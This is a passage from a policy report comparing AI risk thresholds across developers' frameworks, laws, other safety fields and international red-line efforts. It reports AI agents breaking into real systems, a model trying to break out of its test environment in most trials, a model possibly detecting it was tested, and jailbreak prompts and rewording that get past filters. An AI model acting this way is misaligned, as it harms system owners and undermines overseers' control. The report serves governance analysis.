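| AI research automation | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Roughly doubles the 2020–2024 rate of progress, or replaces any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
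| Loss of control | Exploratory tiers, based on how well the model works alone and evades monitoring | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make a later catastrophe much likelier through sabotage | Enough awareness of its situation and stealth that, without extra safeguards, the model might undermine human control |

The frameworks are most similar on weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both consider someone with a basic technical background who is trying to make a known weapon. OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic, for its higher threshold, compares it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed year is a good choice because it stops the baseline from rising with each new model.

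Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though one of its models was among the first to complete the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI research, but Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress, while OpenAI's Critical speed is five times the ordinary rate. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress multiplies "effective" computing power by 9. A year at double the rate would multiply it by 81, and a year at five times the rate would multiply it by about 59,000. A developer whose progress tripled because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold but stay well short of OpenAI's Critical speed.

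Anthropic's threshold for loss of control depends on what a model has access to as well as what it can do, so one could cross it just because a customer or Anthropic gives it more access.

In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a non-binding framework in July 2025. It combines three questions: where people deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. "Yellow lines" serve as early warnings, and "red lines" mark intolerable risks. The laboratory's first tests found no model over a red line. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, but they found that none had done so for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

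### What a crossing triggers

As written, the Shanghai framework has the strictest response. It requires stronger safeguards and a controlled release for models in the yellow zone, and calls for suspending development, deployment or both for models in the red zone.

OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. Google DeepMind's framework calls for a review of the safety argument before an external launch, and before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

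Anthropic's response depends on the danger. At the lower weapons threshold, it promises to filter user requests, control who gets exemptions, and protect model weights against theft. At the higher threshold, it extends protections at least this strong to more kinds of use and shares the most worrying attack routes with policymakers. For misalignment, its own plan is mostly to publish what it knows about its systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring.

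Anthropic also publishes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. If AI can automate AI research, for example, developers should be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal and misuse a model. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it will complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and seek an outside review. Some of these recommendations were unconditional company commitments in the earlier policy, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

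OpenAI had promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) then reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic was the first to apply a precaution of this kind in 2025. That May, it released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger weapons safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recalls that the company announced preparations in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology. OpenAI's governance framework now describes treating a threshold as crossed when tests cannot rule that out.

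Activating safeguards as a precaution helps only if they work. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed earlier. As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but only to "low". A reader who knew only that Anthropic had activated the safeguards would have been too confident that they were working.

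### Astra and the Critical threshold

The best test of a framework so far came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had found that its Astra model could discover unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combine them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra also scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the test's answers were in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while taking the new test.

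OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold evidently changed what the company did, since OpenAI delayed some of Astra's training and release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring needs extra computing equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored.

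It is harder to say whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also has other defences, including filters and restrictions on suspicious accounts, and it concluded that together the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the 2025 framework, had already objected that the framework sets no level of assurance and so commits the company to little.

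The agents that broke into real systems in the Hugging Face incident were below OpenAI's Critical threshold, since Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at that level, was not involved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated it. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, so the models its customers used were under tighter control than some of its own experiments.

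OpenAI later tested for similar behaviour. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, while the more capable Astra never did. Astra may have detected that it was being tested, or better training may have made it less likely to attack. In either case, a threshold based only on ability would rank Astra as the more dangerous model. In August, OpenAI announced that it needed to go beyond its Preparedness Framework and give more attention to how models behave during training.

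### Anthropic's judgements and METR's reviews

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biological threshold, which covers new weapons. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed about the new model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

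*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents that address the company's threshold for accelerating AI research. The safety document for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concludes that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A filing to American investors the next day states that the company had met it, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

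The two statements are compatible. Anthropic's definition covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, so the company can cross the threshold before any particular model does. Acting on expectations gives an earlier warning, but the judgement is difficult for outsiders to check because they would need to see the company's forecasts.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits important information from the public version. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed that threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not, it is unclear whether the requirement applies yet.

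METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February report, in which Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

By August, Anthropic still called the risk low, but its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models, which made the evidence harder to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

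On the same day, METR estimated in a separate assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. METR's figure does not prove that the threshold was met, because Anthropic's definition concerns AI capabilities as a whole.

In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's case on misalignment. METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

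These reviews separate the size of the risk from the quality of the argument, which makes them more useful than a verdict on whether Anthropic followed its policy. But Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's reviews, and in the November assessment it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR on the main point.

On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

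### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, by which the EU means a risk of large-scale harm, if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took fewer operations.

Developers can show that they meet their duties for such models by following the EU's Code of Practice. It names four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Code requires developers to set their own thresholds for each risk. They must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that their model has not reached, and explain which tiers are acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed.

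OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 has three tiers for cyber offence, and the top one matches the Critical threshold that Astra has met. Because the Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, OpenAI would need to add a fourth tier to comply with the Code for Astra.

The law has also widened what OpenAI assesses. The company moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its newer governance framework includes harmful manipulation because the EU's Code lists it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

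California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of three ways:

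- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs every step, because the model is then under human oversight. If a thousand separate attacks each do $2 million of damage, none of them counts as a catastrophe, even though the total is $2 billion. The law requires developers to report loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, so they would not have to report the Hugging Face attack on that ground.

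New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in 2025 with a higher minimum of 100 deaths or serious injuries. The governor signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10^26 operations as one of its criteria for safety duties.

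Companies do not necessarily adopt these legal definitions. OpenAI's governance framework gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as one example of severe harm, leaving out the serious injuries that California includes. Its Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic explicitly declines to use California's definition in its scaling policy, where catastrophic risk means things like threats to human existence. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people could be a catastrophe under California law but not under either company's main framework.

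### One model, several answers

Suppose a developer trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, and it has tripled the speed of the developer's AI research.

| Threshold | Does the model cross it? |
|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes |
| California's computation threshold | No |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks | Yes |
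| Anthropic's thresholds | No for cyberattacks, because none exists; yes for AI research |
| OpenAI's Critical speed for AI research | No |

California's law would not apply to this model, despite its hacking ability. OpenAI would require safeguards during development because of that ability. The hacking ability alone would not trigger any response from Anthropic, but the model's effect on research would trigger the company's most demanding one.

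Some of these differences are harmless. Two countries do not need to choose the same computation threshold, for example. Differences in capability thresholds matter more. If OpenAI announces that a model is Critical and Anthropic announces nothing similar, a government cannot tell whether Anthropic's model is safer or Anthropic's framework lacks that category.

### Who should set the limits

The UN Panel complained in July 2026 that developers define their own risk thresholds, without standardised tests or outside verification. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, makes the same complaint about Astra. It calls OpenAI's disclosure unusually good, but points out that OpenAI defined the "Critical" threshold and the scale it belongs to, and assesses itself. The institute wants a public registry that lists the systems that have crossed important thresholds and the tests behind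 each decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior employee decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes since the previous report to two of the company's thresholds, those for AI research and new weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but a threshold that a company can move as its models approach it does not bind the company as a law would.

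The complaint's point about outside verification has become less accurate since July. METR's work with Anthropic is one example. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes another, a pilot announced in November in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine the company from inside. The pilot's rules cover conflicts of interest and when the assessors can publish. Both arrangements are still voluntary, so the companies could end them, and there is not yet a common test for comparing their results.

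Developers give two main arguments for keeping their thresholds flexible. The first is that nobody can specify the right tests far ahead. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give detailed advance criteria for deciding when a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong argument for safety. Astra's perfect score supports this argument, because a law that named that test in 2025 would have been useless for comparing models a year later.

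The other argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. This might be true, but every leading developer could use it to justify continuing, even if they all agreed that the total risk was too high. Anthropic has tried to discourage this use of the argument by promising to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, and by requiring its board and an oversight trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors.

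The case for flexible tests is much stronger than the case for letting each company choose how much harm is acceptable, because new models can make a test obsolete within months but do not change how bad it would be for 10,000 people to die.

Anthropic and OpenAI partly agree that developers should not be the only judges of their own systems' safety. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants mandatory national rules based on capabilities, and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Until such rules exist, the companies will continue to judge their own safety arguments.

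## Thresholds in nuclear power, aviation, food security and climate policy

If AI developers should not decide alone how much danger is acceptable, someone else has to set the limits. Regulators, aid agencies and governments have set limits in other fields, in very different ways.

| Field | Threshold | Who set it | What a crossing leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | A plant adds at most 0.1% to its neighbours' other risks of accidental death and of death from cancer | The nuclear regulator | No automatic penalty |
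| Aviation | Each kind of catastrophic failure happens less than once per billion flight hours | Aviation regulators | The regulator does not certify the design |
| Food security | Three measures of hunger, malnutrition and death | UN agencies, aid organisations and their partners | A finding of famine, with no legal duty to act |
| Climate | Warming of 1.5°C and 2°C | Governments | No penalty |
| Biosafety | Four levels, based on the pathogen and the planned work | Health agencies | The laboratory needs the matching safeguards |

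### Nuclear power

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted two numerical objectives. For people within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

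Industry guidance that the NRC later endorsed expresses these percentages as yearly probabilities, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. The limits are 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer, which imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500. If 10,000 people lived within a mile of a plant exactly at the first limit, its accidents would cause an average of one prompt death among them every 200 years.

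The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry at that level. It did not claim that a slightly higher figure would be dangerous. Many in the industry wanted 1%, and one industry researcher had proposed an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people a year, 200 times the later limit for prompt deaths. Calculation could not have settled the disagreement, which was about how much risk a plant's neighbours should have to accept.

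Nobody can check such small risks by counting deaths, so engineers estimate how often an accident would severely damage the reactor's core. The usual benchmark is less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. An NRC advisory committee proposed this figure in 1980, before the NRC had proposed the 0.1% objectives from which people often say it was derived. The NRC left it out of the 1986 policy and endorsed it in 1990 as "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". An industry group had defended the same figure by arguing that accidents as serious as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 should be decades apart.

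A plant above the benchmark does not have to shut down. If its owner uses a risk calculation to justify changing how the plant is built or run, the NRC expects the change to reduce the risk or leave it the same. The NRC decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. It uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough.

The world's commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at the benchmark rate, about two cores would have suffered severe damage. Five did at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The comparison is rough, since the NRC did not regulate Chernobyl or Fukushima and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. But it is a reason not to assume that reactors achieve the benchmark rate.

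The NRC's 1986 policy proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once per million reactor-years, but it did not define a large release. The staff worked on a definition for years and gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition combined with that frequency would be far stricter than the policy's health objectives. They later had more success with "large early release", which refers to a serious release before people nearby can evacuate. A government that limited the yearly probability of "loss of control" of AI to one in a million would have the same problem, because experts do not agree on what counts as loss of control.

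The NRC also had difficulty with sabotage, which it left out of the 1983 version of the goals because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". An AI risk goal with the same exclusion would leave out malicious use.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do at least as well, so all the systems on an aircraft together could cause no more than one accident per 10 million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the final step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident:

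1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Each failure condition may therefore cause at most one accident per billion flight hours. This limit assumes that an aircraft has 100 such conditions, which is a round number. An aircraft with 300, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended risk.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test for this directly. Engineers instead calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its components. Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once per 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. But if one in a hundred failures of the main system also disables the backup, perhaps because both run the same faulty software, the chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the limit.

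Hidden failures cause a similar problem. If nobody checks the backup for 1,000 hours, there is on average about a 0.5% chance that it has already failed, so the risk of losing both systems is about 50 times the limit. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the US rules on such failures after accidents and other incidents. The agency had set the earlier criteria in 1970, when aircraft systems were much less interconnected.

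The billion-hour figure comes from guidance on how to comply with the American rule, not from the rule itself. The rule's text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that this guidance does not have the force of law and that manufacturers may show compliance in other ways.

The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a manufacturer cannot justify relying on one part by calculating that it will almost never break. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of the guidance, told engineers to assume that any single part could fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability". For evacuation equipment such as emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of the usual probability calculation, because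 too many different events can lead to an evacuation.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a safety threshold does not help if the manufacturer misclassifies the failure. The aircraft's flight control software could push the nose down because of a fault in one sensor. Boeing had classified this failure as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly, so the strictest requirements, including the billion-hour limit, did not apply. Two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

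Aviation regulators also took a long time to agree with one another. In 1992 the FAA began asking working groups to harmonize the American and European rules on these systems, and it finished in 2024 with some differences remaining. It took this long even though both sides already accepted the basic method and manufacturers were asking for common rules to avoid certifying the same aircraft twice.

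### Famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-phase scale that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to describe hunger. Under its technical manual, an area is in famine when it meets three criteria:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, as measured by weight for height
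- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease

In a district of 100,000 people, the third criterion means 20 deaths a day. These numbers are conventions that specialists agreed on so that "famine" would mean the same thing in Somalia as in Yemen, not judgments about how much hunger is acceptable. Analysts from several organisations examine the evidence together and try to reach a consensus, and an independent committee reviews any possible finding of famine.

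Wars that cause famines also prevent surveys, so the data needed to identify a famine are often missing. The IPC allows a finding of famine "with reasonable evidence" when two criteria are clearly met and analysts judge from other information that the third probably is too. It made such a finding for Gaza Governorate in August 2025. Israel rejected the finding, objecting to the lack of data on deaths and to the assessment of child malnutrition by arm measurements, which have a lower threshold. The IPC replied that its existing rules already allowed those measurements.

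Governments can also refuse to take part. Ethiopia did not endorse the IPC's 2021 analysis of Tigray, and Sudan suspended its participation in December 2024, just before a report found that famine had spread there.

A finding of famine comes late because one of the criteria is based on deaths. An estimated 258,000 people died in the Somali famine of 2010–2012, about half of them before the UN declared it. Aid agencies therefore should not wait for the last phase, famine. According to the Global Observatory, intervention can begin at phase 2, while urgent action is needed from phase 3 on the IPC's own scale.

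An AI assessment body could grade evidence as the IPC does. Loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity, and investigators of an incident may be able to document two of these but only infer the third. Governments would learn more from a report that identified which elements were documented and which was inferred than from a label such as "cannot be ruled out".

### Climate

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The European Union had backed 2°C since 1996, and small island states, some of which could become uninhabitable as the sea rises, pressed for 1.5°C. Scientists have not identified either temperature as the point at which warming becomes unacceptable.

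Scientists informed the choice by describing the effects of each level of warming. A UN review that brought scientists and negotiators together before Paris concluded that 2°C should be defended as an upper limit, and that warming below it was not necessarily safe. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that 70–90% of warm-water coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and over 99% at 2°C. It is a political question whether that difference is worth the cost of faster emission cuts.

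Even simple temperature goals need definitions. The Paris Agreement does not specify which years count as pre-industrial or how long warming must last before it exceeds a goal. Scientists usually compare long-term averages with 1850–1900, so 2024, the first calendar year above 1.5°C, did not by itself mean the world had missed the 1.5°C goal. Missing the goal carries no penalty, because countries choose their own emission targets.

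The climate goals are still useful because anyone can compare them with the measured global temperature and with the sum of countries' pledges. AI risk has no comparable measure, so a government that agreed to keep it "well below" some level might never find out whether it had.

### Biosafety levels

Biosafety levels resemble AI capability thresholds more closely than the other thresholds here, because they link a dangerous property to a set of safeguards without requiring an estimate first of how many people will die. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and National Institutes of Health published the standard American manual in 1984. Harmless strains of *E. coli* need only level 1, while Ebola needs level 4, with sealed suits or cabinets and strict control of the air leaving the laboratory.

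The biosafety level required for work with a pathogen depends on how severe the disease is, how it spreads, whether a vaccine or treatment exists, and what the researchers plan to do. For example, laboratories could run routine tests for the COVID-19 virus at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow it. The same approach would suit AI systems, whose danger depends partly on the tools and access that people give them. When scientists know little about a new pathogen, they start with stricter precautions and relax them as they learn more.

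Anthropic named the tiers in its first safety framework "AI Safety Levels" after the biosafety level system, but the comparison has limits. Doctors can observe what a pathogen does to patients, whereas testers have to guess how much of a model's ability their tests missed. Better software can also make an existing model more capable, which is not true of a stored virus. AI companies supply models to millions of subscribers, but laboratories do not intend to release dangerous pathogens to the public, so biosafety rules are a better guide to securing a model inside a company than to releasing it.

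A safety level protects people only if laboratories follow it. In 2003 and 2004, after the original outbreak had ended, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS in laboratories, and the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory.

### What transfers to AI

The aviation calculation relies on an accident record and on components with known failure rates, and AI has neither. There have been few, if any, AI catastrophes from which to estimate a starting rate. In its September brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI declined to estimate the probability or timing of severe loss of control.

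AI safeguards may also face attackers, who look for flaws in a design in a way that the physical forces on an aircraft wing do not. If two filters each missed one harmful request in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same request once in a million harmful requests. But an attacker can keep rewording a request until it gets past both filters, then reuse and share that wording. The chance that both filters fail against such attackers is close to 100%.

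AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. The FAA was able to take 32 years to revise its rules partly because aircraft from the 1990s still fly much like new ones. A threshold based on the failure rates of one AI model might be out of date when the next model appears.

Setting a total and then dividing it transfers better. In the earlier example of a government that would tolerate 100 additional deaths a year from AI-assisted attacks, ten developers that each used the whole allowance would together cause 1,000. Dividing the allowance equally would give each developer 10. Developers could then no longer each call their own contribution small while the total kept growing, but someone would need authority over all ten to enforce the limits.

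The ban on catastrophic single failures also transfers to AI, and it doesn't require knowing a probability. Nuclear regulators use a similar principle. Under an American licensing rule that took effect in April 2026, applicants may not rely on only one design feature, human action or operating programme to deal with many kinds of accident, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

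An AI developer could apply this by assuming that each safeguard fails and asking what would still stop the system. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to ask what would happen if its agents got around their network restrictions. The answer should have concerned the company, because it was not monitoring the model responsible. Any backup would also need to be independent. A second AI model that monitors the first may miss the same tricks if both were trained similarly.

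### Whether to use numbers at all

American nuclear regulators have recently argued about whether to put numerical limits into law. A paragraph in a draft of the 2026 rule would have turned the 0.1% objectives into requirements for each new plant. An NRC document on the changes explains that the paragraph was deleted because the safety goals apply to plants in general, not to particular ones. Applicants may now propose their own measures of risk, and the objectives are one acceptable choice. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) wrote that "no single regulatory requirement governs whether a plant is 'safe enough'".

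The Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that supports nuclear power, has made a good argument on each side. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53*, it welcomed the removal of the numbers because the health effects were too small to measure while a plant was running, so no owner could show compliance. But in *Part 53*, which is about the final rule, it complains that the rule has no clear definition of "safe enough". Most applicants will use the established benchmarks anyway as a precaution, and the NRC will have an implicit standard instead of an explicit one.

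Risk estimates can also be unreliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes two nuclear plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. The original calculations showed an accident at one to be about 13 times as likely as at the other, but after some recalculation the difference fell to twice as likely. The new figure may well be better, but a regulator who had relied on the first would have been badly misled. Estimates for AI would be even less reliable, because they depend on what attackers choose to do.

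Still, avoiding numbers does not remove the uncertainty. A company that promises to prevent "significant" harm has some level of harm in mind, or will have to choose one when a model is ready, and outsiders cannot challenge that level unless the company discloses it. The NRC's advisers acknowledged in 1979 that decisions would often rest mainly on engineering judgement, but they thought numerical goals would provide a yardstick for that judgement.

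The NRC's use of its safety goals since 1986 is a sensible model for AI. A government could publish how much additional harm it would accept, and use that figure to judge whether its rules for all developers are strict enough. It would not ask a company to prove that a particular model met the figure, because no current test could do so. For individual models, it could rely on requirements that inspectors can check, such as independent safeguards and security that matches the model's abilities. The overall figure would still be rough, so the government should publish the range of risk estimates it compared with the figure, including any above it.

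## Attempts by governments to agree on thresholds

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union met in Seoul and pledged to identify thresholds for severe AI risks. They wanted proposals ready before a summit in Paris in February 2025. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any common threshold.

### What the ministers wrote in Seoul

The signatories included the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

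In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to identify the thresholds at which the risk from an advanced model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Such a threshold shows when a model needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place. The ministers also did not specify what should happen when a model crossed a threshold.

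The governments described two kinds of dangerous model. The first could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" with the "development, production, acquisition or use" of chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. "Meaningfully" is as hard to test as in the developers' frameworks. The wording also leaves out help for state weapons programmes, and the statement has no equivalent passage on nuclear weapons or cyberattacks.

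The second sort of model has a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers' examples were models getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving, and copying and adapting themselves without "explicit human approval or permission". Because of the "or", a model that could deceive its overseers but had no tendency to would count. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, think loss of control requires capability, propensity and opportunity together. The phrase about permission also creates a loophole, since a model that copied itself around the internet because a person told it to would have permission.

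Anyone who tried to turn the wording into tests would have met these problems immediately, but the ministers had promised only to work with companies, academics and civil society "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this more confidently as nations working together on thresholds.

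### Thresholds left to the companies

A day before the ministers published their statement, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, according to The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). Zhipu.ai therefore made a promise about thresholds, although the Chinese government did not.

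According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish, before the summit in France, the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable" unless mitigated. If safeguards could not keep the risk below those thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This commitment is stricter than anything the ministers accepted because it specifies a consequence.

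The weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a common definition, although they promised to take advice from governments and others. Suppose one company considers 1,000 expected deaths intolerable and another sets its limit at 100,000. If each has a model expected to cause 10,000 deaths even with the best safeguards, the first company must stop, but the second can release its model without breaking its promise.

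### Paris and New Delhi

Before the Paris summit, the European think tank CFG recommended a cautious start in *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. It asked governments to agree that they needed standardised international thresholds, settle the terminology, and adopt interim thresholds, expressed in words rather than numbers, that they could improve later.

The summit in February 2025 produced no thresholds, even interim ones. About 60 countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit a year later focused on spreading the benefits of AI and did not set thresholds either.

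The companies' commitments at Seoul made more progress than the governments' did. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and leading developers published frameworks. In practice, then, developers set their own thresholds, and governments had no common standard for judging them.

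### What scientists proposed

Scientists from rival countries had already agreed on specific limits. In March 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and signed a short list of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. They also ruled out systems that greatly help people design weapons of mass destruction, seek undue power, or consistently mislead their developers and regulators about any of these dangers.

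Some of these red lines apply to a system's abilities, while the one about power applies to its actions. The difference matters for cyberattacks because a ban on the ability would rule out models that defenders also use to find and repair flaws, whereas a ban on attacks would allow such models until one carried out an attack. The Seoul approach falls between the two because it permits the ability if the safeguards are good enough.

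The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". It wanted them to build on existing treaties and AI companies' voluntary commitments. The signatories included former heads of state and Nobel laureates, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

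With less than four weeks left, governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. But the campaign did keep diplomats and officials discussing the idea. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks about how to make red lines measurable and enforceable. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification.

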